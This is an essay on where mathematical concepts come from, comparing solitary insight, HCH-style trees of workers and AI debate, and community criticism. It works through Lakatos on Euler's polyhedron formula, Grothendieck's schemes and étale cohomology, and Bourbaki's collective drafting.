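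In Harth's idealized version of debate, one debater gives an answer and a list of statements that together imply it. The opponent picks the statement that looks weakest, and the first debater explains that one in the same way. Eventually the first debater stops, and the judge has to verify only the last statement picked. Harth describes this as almost the same as HCH with an oracle that supplies the decompositions.

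His example is the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. A debater who knows the proof can open by claiming that, from any finite list of primes, one can construct a prime not on the list. A worker in HCH has to think of asking whether this is possible, and many people would not. Harth formalizes this difference with a claim that has n possible explanations, only one of which is easy to verify. A worker who can examine 100 of them at random succeeds with probability 100/n, which becomes tiny as n grows. A debater who already knows the easily verified explanation succeeds however large n is.

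In the chessboard problem, the debater would present the colouring. If the opponent disputed that every domino covers one square of each colour, the judge could check this in a minute. In debate, therefore, the AI systems propose concepts and people only judge them. This is an advantage if AI systems are better than people at finding concepts, but it means that a successful debate is no evidence that short-lived workers could have found the concept themselves.

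### Trees written by people who know the answer

The chessboard table was easy to write for anyone who already knew about the colouring, which is the same advantage a debater has. It shows that a path of small questions to the concept exists, as Christiano's view requires, but it leaves out nearly all the questions that someone without the answer might have asked. If six steps each offered ten equally sensible questions, only one of them useful, a worker guessing at every step would succeed once in a million attempts. A tree that tried every question would need a million branches for six steps and a trillion for twelve. A million is the size of the third level in Ought's thought experiment, so the six-step tree is feasible in principle.

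A fairer test would use people who don't know the answer. Shah's example is to give the last problem in a differential geometry textbook to people who have never studied the subject and have ten minutes each, which is too little time to read the book. Harth gave 85% odds that Ought would not manage something similar with thirty minutes per person, even if workers could consult the same colleague repeatedly.

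Christiano was more hopeful, even about Hessian-free optimization, and expected good demonstrations within one or two years. These would be partial, because models would do some of the work or some steps would be left unexpanded until a critic challenged them. When a reader asked two years later, he reported reasonable progress on easier problems, but "much slower than I had hoped". He attributed the delay mostly to people, institutions and the difficulty of getting things done. Even the textbook problem would be easier in one respect than finding a new concept, because the book already contains the definitions the workers need.

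## The view that communities make concepts through proof and criticism

On a third view, definitions come from people who share a problem, criticize one another's proofs and revise their vocabulary in response, sometimes over several generations. Mathematicians often disagree about what their terms mean, and may discover this only when someone challenges a proof. Christiano's tree of workers and the solitary mathematician of the one-mind view both start instead from a problem whose terms are settled, and look for a concept that will solve it.

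The best-known defender of this view is the philosopher Imre Lakatos. His *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963) argues that mathematics grows through "the incessant improvement of guesses by speculation and criticism", rather than by accumulating theorems known for certain. The work is a dialogue in which a teacher and advanced pupils argue about a single formula, and its footnotes give the real history of the debate.

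### Euler's formula and a proof of it

A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces. Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750 that the numbers of vertices (V), edges (E) and faces (F) always seem to satisfy V − E + F = 2. A cube, for example, has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

Euler wanted to classify polyhedra, much as one classifies polygons by their number of sides. Counting faces was not enough, since a square pyramid and a triangular prism both have five. Lakatos thinks the key was inventing the concepts of vertex and edge. Euler introduced a new Latin word for an edge, because the old one meant the side of a polygon.

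René Descartes had come very close to Euler's formula in about 1639. He knew that the faces of a polyhedron have 2F + 2V − 4 corners in total, and that this total is twice the number of edges. Setting 2E equal to 2F + 2V − 4 gives Euler's formula, but Descartes did not take that step. Lakatos attributes this to Descartes still thinking in terms of angles and faces. The case is awkward for the one-mind view, because one person knew both facts and still did not form the concept.

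The teacher's proof, which is based on one that Augustin-Louis Cauchy published in 1811, has three steps:

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. Only F has changed, so it is enough to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network. For the cube, 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which leaves the total unchanged. The cube's network needs five diagonals, and 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
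3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either a face and one edge, or a face, two edges and a vertex, so the total again stays the same. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

Each step relies on a lemma, and the pupils doubt all three. Lakatos describes a proof as a way of breaking a conjecture into lemmas. He considers this useful even if some of the lemmas are false, because it gives critics more claims to examine. One pupil points out that removing a triangle from the middle of the network takes away a face but no edge. The teacher therefore allows only boundary triangles to be removed. The pupil then removes them in an order that leaves two separate pieces, and the teacher responds by claiming only that some safe order exists. So far no objection has refuted the formula itself, because it is true of the cube.

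### Barring monsters and finding the guilty lemma

Other examples break the formula. A cube with a smaller cubical cavity inside it has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A picture frame with a diagonal joint across each corner on the front and back gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Simon Lhuilier published both in 1812–13. He got the idea for the hollow cube from a friend's mineral collection, in which some transparent crystals had other crystals inside them.

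One response is to deny that these objects are polyhedra, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. The pupil Delta redefines a polyhedron as a surface made of polygons, so that the hollow cube becomes two polyhedra. A classmate then joins two triangular pyramids at a single vertex, which gives 7 − 12 + 8 = 3. Delta then also requires that exactly two faces meet at every edge, and that one can travel between any two faces without passing through a vertex. The picture frame still satisfies this definition. August Möbius gave a similar one in 1865, and Lakatos complains that modern textbooks repeat it without saying which objects it was meant to exclude.

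A pupil sarcastically suggests that Delta define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. Richard Baltzer had more or less proposed this in 1860. This definition makes the theorem trivially true and removes any reason to study the subject.

A more modest response is to restrict the theorem to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. The restricted theorem is true, but it leaves out many other polyhedra that satisfy the formula. One is a cube with a face replaced by a pyramid-shaped dent, so that four triangles slope inwards from the face's edges to a new vertex. It has 9 vertices, 16 edges and 9 faces, and 9 − 16 + 9 = 2. The restriction also doesn't explain why the frame fails, since the proof doesn't use convexity as such.

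The teacher instead looks for the lemma that the frame violates. It is the one in step 1, because the frame still has a hole through it after losing a face and will not lie flat. The teacher turns this lemma into a condition, calling a polyhedron "simple" if it can be stretched flat after a face is removed. A pupil answers with a small cube sitting in the middle of a larger cube's top face. This object is simple, but V − E + F = 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. It violates the lemma in step 2, because the top of the large cube is now a ring, and a line from its inner boundary to its outer one does not cut it in two. The teacher calls a face "simply connected" if every diagonal cuts it in two. The improved theorem is that V − E + F = 2 for every simple polyhedron whose faces are all simply connected.

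Both conditions came from the proof. Nobody would have had much reason to ask whether a solid can be laid flat after a face is removed if Cauchy's argument had not depended on it. Sorting examples by whether they obey the formula would not have revealed the conditions. Without its mitre joints, the picture frame has two ring-shaped faces and gives 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. It obeys the formula by coincidence, because the hole lowers the total by 2 and each ring-shaped face raises it by 1.

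The new definition still doesn't settle every case. A cylinder has three faces, two circular edges and no vertices, so it gives 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 instead of the 2 in Euler's formula. Its faces have no diagonals, so the pupils disagree about whether "every diagonal divides the face" is true of them.

But the definition also covers things that Euler would not have called polyhedra. A political map on a globe satisfies both conditions, provided that no country surrounds another as South Africa surrounds Lesotho. The faces need not be flat, nor the edges straight. According to a passage quoted in The n-Category Café's *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), mathematicians may then look for the new concept in other proofs, and the old counterexamples may lead to new fields. In this case the field was topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending. Bağçe and Başkent (2009) give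 a topological counterpart for each of the dialogue's examples. The hollow cube has two separate surfaces, each contributing 2, and the frame's surface is a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut, for which the total is always 0.

### Whether Lakatos tidied the history

The main objection is that mathematicians did not behave like this. Lakatos himself calls the dialogue "distilled" history and admits that the pupils' doubts about the three lemmas never occurred to Cauchy. In the dialogue, the hollow cube is used to attack step 1 of the proof, but the real Lhuilier was looking at crystals and did not know Cauchy's proof. Careful analysis of the proof came decades later, and J. C. Becker pointed out one of its hidden assumptions only in 1869.

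Knowledge also spread slowly in the real community. The editor who published Lhuilier's paper remarked that he already knew both counterexamples. According to Lakatos, Johann Grunert was still unaware of the picture frame fourteen years later, and Louis Poinsot forty-five years later.

Lakatos later defended this way of writing history in general terms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains. A "rational reconstruction" presents an episode as a series of reasonable responses to a problem as the people involved saw it. Where that fails, the historian has to add outside causes such as politics. The facts still constrain the story, because a theory of rationality that makes too much of the past look irrational counts as a bad theory. This reasonably defends the dialogue as an explanation of why "simple polyhedron" is a good definition. It helps much less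 with how people find definitions, because the evidence for that is the untidy order of events.

Critics also object that Lakatos generalized from very few cases, chiefly polyhedra and Cauchy's mistaken theorem about sums of continuous functions. The philosopher David Corfield, writing on the group blog The n-Category Café, agreed that Lakatos was right to look at dialogue, but thought "proofs and refutations" would misdescribe the blog's own discussions of "generalized smooth spaces", a broader setting for calculus. Corfield (2002) had earlier complained that the mathematical knowledge Lakatos cared about most still took the form of theoretical statements. Choosing among several sound definitions is hard to explain in those terms, since there may be no counterexample to any of them.

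A defender of this view can give up the claim that one method fits every case. *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics*, a long critique of Lakatos by the logician Solomon Feferman, defends logic as a way to analyse the structure underlying mathematics, but ends by suggesting how to combine this approach with Lakatos's. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how researchers around 1900 debated which axioms to adopt, because small differences in wording affected what they could prove. Such debates are better evidence for the broad claim that criticism shapes concepts than for Lakatos's particular sequence of steps.

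### Scholze on finding the right problem

Peter Scholze's years of work on diamonds seemed to favour the one-mind view, but he has also said, in a remark that Bessis quotes, that "it is impossible to find the right definitions by pure thought". Scholze adds that one has to detect the problems where progress will require a new key concept. He says that finding the definitions, not the proofs, was by far the main difficulty in writing his paper on diamonds.

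This fits the polyhedron story well, since "simple" would have been a pointless adjective before anyone had a proof that needed it. Mathematicians also get their problems largely from other people, even if they then work on them alone. In an interview quoted in ScienceBlogs' *Scholze über mathematische Forschung* (2021), Scholze describes his work as rephrasing what others have done, sometimes combining it with something else he has learned, until it suddenly seems to mean something different. He may be being modest, but if his description is accurate, the community supplies the material and one person rewords it, which partly supports both views.

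### How a community differs from HCH

In HCH, questions go down the tree and answers come back up, but the polyhedron examples had to move sideways and backwards. Lhuilier's crystals mattered to a proof he did not know, so someone had to bring the example to people working on a different question. Mathematicians then had to return to results that their predecessors considered finished, because the example changed what "polyhedron" should mean in them. Suppose one worker in a tree discovers the picture frame while a hundred others are proving lemmas under the old definition. Whoever set their questions must realize that the definition is at fault, rewrite it and send all the questions out again.

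Members of a community also stay for years and can change their minds. Poinsot wrote in 1809 that Euler's formula fails for some star-shaped polyhedra, and in 1858 that it holds for every polyhedron, apparently because he had started to count their faces as triangles. A worker with only fifteen minutes has no earlier opinion to reconsider, but Poinsot's example also shows that people don't always improve their opinions when they revise them after long experience.

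The question also changed. Euler set out to classify solids, and his successors ended up with a theory of surfaces. The person at the top of HCH asks a particular question. If the tree returned a better question instead of an answer, that person would have to recognize it as better.

Supporters of HCH could reply that Lakatos's dialogue already gives them a procedure to divide among workers, since most of its turns are short. One worker could list the lemmas in a proof, others could look for counterexamples to each, and another could turn a failed lemma into a condition. This is more promising than guessing definitions at random, because each failure points to a particular step. But the procedure needs a proof to start from, and it doesn't explain how to think of treating a solid as a rubber sheet. It also doesn't settle when to accept a counterexample. Delta makes no logical mistake in excluding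 the frame, and the reason to include it became clear only as topology developed.

### Where the three views disagree

Part of the disagreement is historical and concerns who made the great concepts and how they shared the work. If the one-mind view is right, one person had most of the relevant facts in mind when the definition appeared. Evidence that contributors typically worked from short, self-contained instructions would support the tree view. Repeated changes to a definition in response to other people's objections would support the community view. A famous name on a concept doesn't settle this, because it could belong to the person who found the idea or the one who wrote the final version.

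The views also differ on whether understanding can be conveyed in writing, which is all that workers in a tree have to go on. William Thurston's remark about a "living community" suggests that mathematicians pass on much of what they know through conversation and long acquaintance. If they do, workers in a tree would miss that knowledge, however good their notes.

Another dispute is whether people can judge a definition's worth piece by piece, as Christiano's search requires. A single counterexample may expose a bad definition, but showing that a definition is good may take a survey of a whole subject or decades of use. Bessis argues that mathematicians long avoided judging concepts directly, because solving a big conjecture served as proof of a real conceptual advance.

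All three views rely on the assumption that hard problems need new concepts, which may be false. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research questions for AI systems. Daniel Litt, a mathematician whom Bessis quotes, estimated that the combined attempts had solved six to eight of them. He noted that the human authors often developed useful new objects and terms while writing their solutions, whereas the models "usually just plow ahead". Bessis considers the questions closer to technical lemmas than to serious papers, so they are weak evidence about the hardest problems. If those problems can also be solved without new concepts, a tree of workers could prove great theorems without finding the concepts people would want in order to understand them.

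## Grothendieck's schemes and who did the work

Between about 1958 and 1970, algebraic geometers replaced the basic definitions of their subject. Several of them have described how they shared the work, so the episode gives some evidence about where concepts come from. Alexander Grothendieck introduced most of the new definitions. He mainly wanted to prove conjectures that André Weil published in 1949 about counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems.

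### Counting the points of a curve

In arithmetic modulo 5, the only numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and one replaces every result by its remainder on division by 5. These numbers form a finite field, which means one can also divide by any of them except 0. On the curve y² = x³ + x + 1, the right-hand side is 1 when x is 0, 2 or 3, so y can be 1 or 4. When x is 4, the right-hand side is 4, so y can be 2 or 3. When x is 1, the right-hand side is 3, which has no square root. This gives eight points, and geometers add one at infinity, so the curve has N = 9 points.

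A straight line over a field with q elements has q + 1 points, again counting one at infinity. Weil proved in the 1940s that a smooth curve has roughly the same number: |N − (q + 1)| ≤ 2g√q. Here N is the curve's number of points and g is its genus, the number of holes in the surface that its complex solutions form. This curve has genus 1 (the surface is a torus) and q is 5, so the bound is 2√5, or about 4.47. The curve has 9 points and the line has 6, a difference of 3.

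For this curve, the count over one field determines the counts over larger ones. There is a field with 5ʳ elements for every r. The one with 25 elements consists of the numbers a + b√2, with a and b taken modulo 5. Let α and β be the complex numbers whose sum is 6 − 9 = −3 and whose product is 5. Over the field with 5ʳ elements, the curve has 1 − (αʳ + βʳ) + 5ʳ points, or 9, 27 and 108 for r = 1, 2 and 3. Both α and β have absolute value √5. A curve of genus g has 2g such numbers, each of absolute value √q, which explains the bound.

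Weil conjectured that similar formulas hold in every dimension, for smooth varieties with no points missing at infinity. (A variety is a shape defined by polynomial equations.) Each number in the formula has a degree i and absolute value (√q)ⁱ. If the variety comes from equations that also make sense over the complex numbers, the number of terms of degree i equals the number of i-dimensional holes in the complex shape.

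A finite set of points has no holes, but holes matter here because of a link through fixed points. In any field that contains the numbers modulo 5, the equation x⁵ = x holds only for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The points over the small field are therefore the ones that stay fixed when both coordinates are raised to the fifth power. Topologists already had Solomon Lefschetz's formula, which counts a map's fixed points from its effect on the holes of a space. For example, reflecting a circle across a diameter reverses the direction around the hole, which counts as −1, so the formula gives 1 − (−1) = 2 fixed points. A rotation preserves the direction and gives 1 − 1 = 0.

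To apply this formula, mathematicians needed a theory of holes, known as cohomology, for varieties over finite fields. In his memoir *Récoltes et Semailles*, Grothendieck (1986) doubted that anyone except himself and Jean-Pierre Serre had really believed such a theory was possible. He thought even Weil had not.

### From rings to schemes

A ring is a collection of things that one can add, subtract and multiply, such as the integers. An ideal is a part of a ring that contains the sum of any two of its members and the product of any member with anything in the ring. For example, the multiples of 6 form an ideal in the integers. An ideal is prime if it is not the whole ring and contains a product only when it contains at least one of the factors. The multiples of 6 are not a prime ideal because they include 2 × 3 but neither 2 nor 3. The multiples of 5 are a prime ideal, and so is the ideal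 whose only member is 0.

Grothendieck took the prime ideals of a ring as the points of a space, and the elements of the ring as functions on it. For polynomials in x with complex coefficients, this gives back the usual line. Each complex number a corresponds to the ideal of multiples of x − a, and a polynomial has its ordinary value there. The ideal {0} is an extra point that stands for a typical point of the line. The integers also form a space, with one point for each prime number and one for {0}. The value of 15 at the point 7 is its remainder on division by 7, which is 1. Its value is 0 at 3 and 5, so 15 is a function with two zeros. A scheme is anything one can assemble from spaces of this kind, together with their functions, much as a globe can be assembled from flat maps.

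Two schemes can have the same points but different functions. The line y = 0 touches the parabola y = x² where x² = 0, and it crosses the line y = x where x = 0. Both equations have the same single solution, so the set of points is the same for touching and crossing. The only functions on the scheme of x = 0 are constants, while on the scheme of x² = 0 the function x is not zero but its square is. A polynomial f(x) becomes f(0) + f′(0)x on this second scheme, because all the higher powers of x vanish, so the scheme retains both the value and the slope of f at the point.

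The greater generality also saves work. Consider the family of complex curves y² = x³ + x + t, with one curve for each number t. A curve has a kink or crosses itself where y² − x³ − x − t and its derivatives, which are 2y and 3x² + 1 up to sign, are all zero. Eliminating x and y from these three expressions leaves 2(4 + 27t²), which must be zero if all three are. So every curve in the family is smooth except for two values of t. If we instead fix t = 1 and work modulo different primes, the same calculation leaves 62, or 2 × 31, so the curve y² = x³ + x + 1 is smooth modulo every prime other than 2 and 31.

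Both are families over a space, whose points are the values of t in one case and the prime numbers in the other. A single proof shows in both cases that if the typical member is smooth, then all but finitely many members are. Earlier geometers had a separate notion of variety for each prime. Grothendieck compared a scheme to a fan that joins these separate varieties as its branches.

### Étale cohomology

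Schemes did not immediately supply the missing theory of holes. Cohomology detects a hole from the way regions overlap when they cover a space. For example, three arcs can cover a circle so that each overlaps the next but no point lies in all three, and this pattern reveals the hole. On an algebraic curve, the natural regions are the curve with finitely many points removed. Any two of them overlap almost everywhere, so their overlaps don't reveal holes. While a prisoner of war, Jean Leray had invented sheaves, which attach data such as functions to each region of a space. In 1955 Serre had used sheaves to do a great deal with the large regions found on algebraic curves, but his methods did not give the holes that Weil's formulas required.

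Grothendieck solved this by using certain maps into a space in place of its regions. One example is the map that sends each nonzero complex number z to z². Every nonzero number has two square roots, so this map covers the complex plane without 0 twice. Someone who walks once around the missing point while keeping track of a square root will end up at the other root, so the map can be used to detect the hole. Squaring is pure algebra, so the same construction works over finite fields, except those where 2 = 0. Maps like this one, without folds or branch points, are examples of étale maps, and étale cohomology uses them in the way that cohomology of ordinary shapes uses overlapping regions.

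In étale cohomology, the curve modulo 5 has two independent one-dimensional holes, as a torus does. Raising coordinates to the fifth power acts on these holes with eigenvalues α and β. By Lefschetz's fixed-point formula, applying this map r times fixes 1 − (αʳ + βʳ) + 5ʳ points, which is the count above.

### The rising sea

Grothendieck disliked attacking a well-defined problem directly. In his memoir, as Jackson retells it in *Comme Appelé du Néant*, he compares that approach to opening a nut with a hammer and chisel. He preferred to soften the shell in water, or to leave it out in the sun and rain until it opened. Steven Landsburg, an economist trained in mathematics, translates the passage on the blog The Big Questions, where the shell softens over weeks and months until "hand pressure is enough". Grothendieck also called his method a rising sea, because general theory slowly surrounds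 a problem until nothing is left to attack.

In practice, this meant trying to prove a statement only once it was almost obvious. The algebraic geometer Arthur Ogus told Jackson that someone who finds a statement hard should go back and do more preparatory work. Grothendieck wrote that once he understood a statement and its context, the proof was often little more than routine. His method therefore produces theories that are easy to divide into lemmas, and the hard part is deciding what to generalize and how far.

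His colleagues thought this decision took talent. Nicholas Katz told Jackson that in less gifted hands the same approach leads to "sterile generalities". John Tate described Grothendieck's knack for stripping away just enough that what remained was neither a special case nor a vacuum. It is hard to see how anyone could turn this knack into instructions for a worker who sees only one subquestion.

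Grothendieck's method also differs from the process Lakatos described in his history of polyhedra, in which counterexamples forced people to revise a definition. David Mumford said Grothendieck never really worked on examples, and doubted that looking at one would have helped him. According to a well-known story, someone suggested that Grothendieck consider an actual prime number, and he proposed 57, which is not prime because it equals 3 × 19.

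### Authors and drafters

Most accounts of who did what rely partly on Grothendieck's memoir, which is not always reliable. He wrote it years after leaving the mathematical world, and in much of it he accuses his former students of burying his work. Milne, in *Grothendieck and Me*, calls this conspiracy theory delusional. Milne is an interested party, because Grothendieck named him as a participant in the supposed fraud, but he gives specific counterexamples. For instance, Grothendieck complained that he had received no credit for motives, one of his most ambitious ideas. According to Milne, at least four published accounts had clearly credited Grothendieck by 1970.

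The memoir is more believable about what Grothendieck owed to others, since this undercuts his picture of himself as a solitary worker. Herreman collects these passages in *Découvrir et transmettre* but does not check them against other evidence. Grothendieck avoided reading mathematics and preferred to have people explain it to him. Serre taught him much of what he knew about sheaves and, in 1955, told him about the Weil conjectures in terms of cohomology, which caught his interest as a bare statement would not have. Serre also supplied the problems behind many of Grothendieck's largest projects. Grothendieck named Serre's 1955 paper on sheaves as the main, and perhaps the only, outside inspiration for the first work on schemes.

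Grothendieck then wrote up his enormous theory with Jean Dieudonné, an established mathematician more than twenty years older. They wrote the eight volumes of *Éléments de géométrie algébrique* (EGA) between 1960 and 1967. Landsburg, who reports the story second hand and invites corrections, says that Dieudonné began editing at five every morning so that he could work before Grothendieck arrived at eight and started talking again.

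The other major series, *Séminaire de géométrie algébrique* (SGA), grew out of lectures. Grothendieck gave the first two seminars alone, between 1960 and 1962, to an audience of about ten. In later years, students and colleagues took notes, filled in details and brought him drafts. Herreman distinguishes the author of an idea from the person who drafts it, and notes that collaborators often wrote up entire SGA lectures. Writing was essential to how Grothendieck made discoveries, but he was willing to let others write the public explanations of them.

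Grothendieck regarded drafting as skilled work. He thought it had taken him more than ten years to master, and he made sure his students learned it. He spent years writing and rewriting the text of SGA 4, the seminar on étale cohomology, and had others do the same. The published version ran to 1,583 pages.

| Person | Main contribution | Did it include new concepts? |
|---|---|---|
| Leray | Sheaves, before Grothendieck entered the field | Yes |
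| Serre | Sheaf methods in algebraic geometry, explanations and problems | Yes |
| Grothendieck | Schemes, étale cohomology, the overall plan and many of the proofs | Yes, most of them |
| Dieudonné | Writing EGA with Grothendieck | Few, though he suggested the name "smooth morphism" |
| Michael Artin | Central theorems of étale cohomology, and SGA 4 with Grothendieck and Verdier | Mainly proofs in this period |
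| Jean-Louis Verdier | Derived categories, duality theorems and SGA 4 | Yes |
| Luc Illusie | Writing up the missing proofs in SGA 5 | Mainly exposition in that volume |

Most of the tasks Grothendieck handed out were drafting, filling in details and working out parts of a theory whose outline he had already chosen. Verdier's thesis comes closest to a counterexample. Grothendieck had the idea of derived categories, a setting for calculations in cohomology, but he left the details to Verdier, who had to find suitable axioms for them and arrived at the triangulated category, a concept in its own right. But Verdier was a research student who could talk to Grothendieck regularly for years, and nobody in the group was in a position like that of a worker with fifteen minutes and a single page of instructions.

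Some tasks went undone because Grothendieck never clearly assigned them. He considered a list of six operations, with rules connecting them, to be the core of his work on cohomology. He assumed that one of his students would spend a few days or weeks writing them up systematically, and says that nobody did. Zoghman Mebkhout, who learned the subject from Grothendieck's publications and never attended the seminars, first heard of the six operations from Grothendieck himself in 1983. Mebkhout had already proved an important theorem by then, so the published theory was enough for an outsider to do original work, even though it left out what Grothendieck considered the main idea.

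### Deligne's proof and Serre's question

The last and hardest of the Weil conjectures concerned absolute values. Grothendieck and his collaborators had proved most of the others with étale cohomology, although Bernard Dwork had proved one of them first, in 1960, by a different method. In the late 1960s Grothendieck proposed deriving the last one from what he called the standard conjectures. Roughly, these state that certain constructions in cohomology come from subvarieties, and that a positivity property of complex varieties also holds over other fields. The last Weil conjecture would then follow by a fairly short argument, similar to one Serre had already found for complex varieties.

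Pierre Deligne, a former student of Grothendieck, proved the last conjecture in 1973 without them and published the proof in 1974. He relied heavily on étale cohomology, but also used a method that Robert Rankin had developed in 1939 to estimate the coefficients of modular forms. Landsburg describes the proof as mostly immersion in Grothendieck's sea, with a chisel used at the last minute.

One step of Deligne's proof is very different from waiting for a nut to soften. For varieties of even dimension d, he first proved a bound that was slightly too weak. If B = (√q)ᵈ is the conjectured absolute value of a number α in the middle degree, the weak bound is |α| ≤ B√q. The same bound applies to a larger variety made from k copies of the original, which has αᵏ among its numbers. This gives |α|ᵏ ≤ Bᵏ√q, so |α| is at most B times the k-th root of √q. For q = 5, this extra factor is about 2.24 for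 one copy and 1.008 for a hundred. It approaches 1 as k grows, so |α| ≤ B. A symmetry between the numbers then gives |α| ≥ B. The argument needs no new definition, but it depends on étale cohomology.

Delegating the drafting also caused a problem. According to Milne, nobody had properly written up and published the proofs of the Lefschetz formulas that Deligne's argument needed, and some mathematicians thought Deligne should therefore not receive a Fields Medal. Illusie took on what Milne calls the "rather thankless task" of writing them up. The proofs appeared in 1977, more than ten years after Grothendieck's seminar on the subject.

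In 1986 Grothendieck still regarded the standard conjectures as one of the two most fundamental open questions in algebraic geometry. Mathematicians have since proved further special cases. In 2021, for example, Giuseppe Ancona proved the positivity statement for four-dimensional abelian varieties, which are higher-dimensional relatives of the curve above. As of 2025, the conjectures were still open in general. Waiting for the planned route would therefore have delayed the proof of the last Weil conjecture by at least fifty years.

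Serre raised the general issue in a 1986 letter to Grothendieck, which Landsburg quotes. He agreed that dissolving problems in a rising tide of theory had worked for algebraic geometry and for topological vector spaces, the subject of Grothendieck's early research, but found it "not so clear for number theory". He wondered whether Grothendieck had realized this in about 1968–1970 and had stopped because the remaining questions called for a style he disliked. Landsburg knows of no reply. Serre's explanation is only a guess, and Jackson describes a more immediate reason for Grothendieck to leave his institute, a dispute over its military funding. Deligne's proof is better evidence that the method has limits.

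### What one person contributed

Grothendieck believed that creation depends on the capacity to be alone. As a student in Montpellier, he spent three years working out a theory of length, area and volume by himself, then learned in Paris that Henri Lebesgue had developed essentially the same theory decades earlier. He never regretted the time, because he thought it had taught him to trust his own judgment over a group's consensus. Solitude in this sense means independent judgment, which Grothendieck could maintain while talking constantly with Serre.

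Grothendieck thought it almost certain that others would have introduced schemes within ten or twenty years, if only as "shabby barracks" compared with what he built. Others were already close to the basic definition. Claude Chevalley had used the word "scheme" for a more limited notion, and Pierre Cartier recalled that André Martineau had suggested to Serre that the prime ideals of any commutative ring could serve as a foundation for the subject. Someone with the right background could have made the same suggestion in a few minutes.

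Judging the idea of schemes took much longer than proposing it. Many of Grothendieck's expert colleagues did not take schemes seriously, and he needed months of intense work on his own to convince himself that the new language could do everything the old one did. This is a difficulty for Christiano's proposal to replace insight with search. A search might well have produced the definition of a scheme, but experts who knew far more than any short-lived worker were inclined to reject it. A tree of workers could in principle have repeated Grothendieck's months of testing, since much of it meant checking that known results still held in the new setting, but the workers would have had to decide to spend that effort on an idea that looked unpromising.

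The community influenced which concepts survived more than how people found them. Grothendieck considered the topos, which represents a space by the collection of all the sheaves on it, his deeper idea. He thought nobody else would have had the faith to develop it. He added hundreds of pages on topoi to the published version of SGA 4, expanding 112 pages to 512. Milne replies that Grothendieck's earlier, simpler definition is perfectly adequate for étale cohomology, so many people who worked on it ignored topoi. They readily adopted schemes, and Katz found it hard to remember how he had thought before schemes.

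This history supports the one-mind view better than the tree view, but Serre chose many of the problems and explained much of the background. It can't show that a tree would have failed, because nobody tried one. Relying on one person did have a practical limit. David Ruelle, a colleague at Grothendieck's institute, told Jackson that Grothendieck worked on foundations twelve hours a day, seven days a week, for ten years. Ruelle estimated that Grothendieck had finished level −1 of a building that needed about ten levels, and was working on level 0. Grothendieck had not learned to build on this scale by himself. Of the twenty or so colleagues he saw regularly, more than half were active members of Bourbaki, a group that settled its definitions by arguing about them.

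## How the Bourbaki group settled definitions together

Nicolas Bourbaki was the pen name of a group of mostly French mathematicians who tried to choose the basic concepts of much of mathematics and present them in one treatise. They originally meant only to replace a textbook. In 1934 Henri Cartan and André Weil were teaching calculus at the University of Strasbourg from a standard work by Édouard Goursat, which they found inadequate. Borel (1998), a member for twenty years, recalls in *Twenty-Five Years with Nicolas Bourbaki, 1949–1973* that Cartan kept pestering Weil about how to present the material until Weil suggested they settle the matter by writing a new book.

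The other founders who did most to shape the project were Claude Chevalley, Jean Delsarte and Jean Dieudonné. All five had studied at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. At the first meeting, in December 1934, Weil proposed to fix the content of the university calculus course for 25 years. The group adopted its name in July 1935 at a meeting of nine mathematicians, who were all about thirty, according to CNRS News.

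### From a calculus textbook to structures

Cartan wanted the work to stay under 1,200 pages and leave out algebra, but the others disagreed. *Projets collectifs et personnels autour de Bourbaki* (Ricotier, 2021) traces what happened next using the group's archives and Cartan's teaching notebooks. Bourbaki's book needed some preliminaries on sets, algebra and topology. Members found most existing books on these subjects unsatisfactory, so they decided to start from scratch, and the preliminaries kept growing. Cartan's first draft on sets, in 1935, took the idea of a set for granted and assumed that the reader could count. A later draft by Weil opened with a chapter on mathematical reasoning and was far too technical for a calculus course.

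The treatise, *Éléments de mathématique*, ran to more than 7,000 pages. Its unifying idea was the structure, a set together with operations or relations that obey stated axioms. For example, the integers under addition and the rotations of a square both form groups, so any theorem that follows from the group axioms applies to both. Bourbaki's three basic kinds of structure concerned calculation, order and nearness. The real numbers have all three, since one can add them, compare them and ask whether a sequence of them approaches a limit. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Nicolas Bourbaki* (2008), the treatise therefore had to develop a lot of algebra and topology before it could introduce the real numbers, which a calculus textbook needs almost at once.

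### Drafts, shouting and vetoes

Krömer (2006), in *La « machine de Grothendieck » se fonde-t-elle seulement sur des vocables métamathématiques ?*, describes how the group worked in the 1950s. The group chose a subject and asked one member to report on the main results and methods. It then divided the material into chapters and asked a different member to write a draft. At the group's next congress, someone read the draft aloud, line by line, and anyone could interrupt. The group decided on changes, often adopting a completely new point of view, and asked another member to write the next draft. Some subjects went through ten versions. Dieudonné wrote the final text once the others thought a chapter was ready or had grown tired of it.

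Every member had to consent to publication. Borel's first congress sounded to him like "two or three monologues shouted at top voice". Weil later explained that the disorder was deliberate. Nobody chaired the meetings or owned a topic, and Weil thought better organization would have produced "a treatise like any other".

The group could reopen any decision. In March 1936 the members present agreed to put the real numbers inside the topology book, as Delsarte wanted. Cartan then arrived and, according to the minutes, "traitorously" took advantage of Delsarte's absence to change everyone's mind. By September the real numbers were back in the topology book. A great deal of work also went unused. Weil wrote more than 260 pages on curved spaces and their symmetries, based on a notion of "nearby points", and Roger Godement added about 150 more, but Bourbaki never published anything on the idea.

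The first chapters on topology took almost five years from the first plan to print. The archives are incomplete, but Ricotier reconstructs at least four drafts by three people:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 1935 | The group adopts a very short plan and asks Weil and René de Possel to report |
| November 1935 | De Possel gives a talk, and some members are unhappy with the existing notion of a topological space |
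| March 1936 | The group discusses a report by Weil |
| September 1936 | It discusses a full draft by Weil and asks Szolem Mandelbrojt for a new one |
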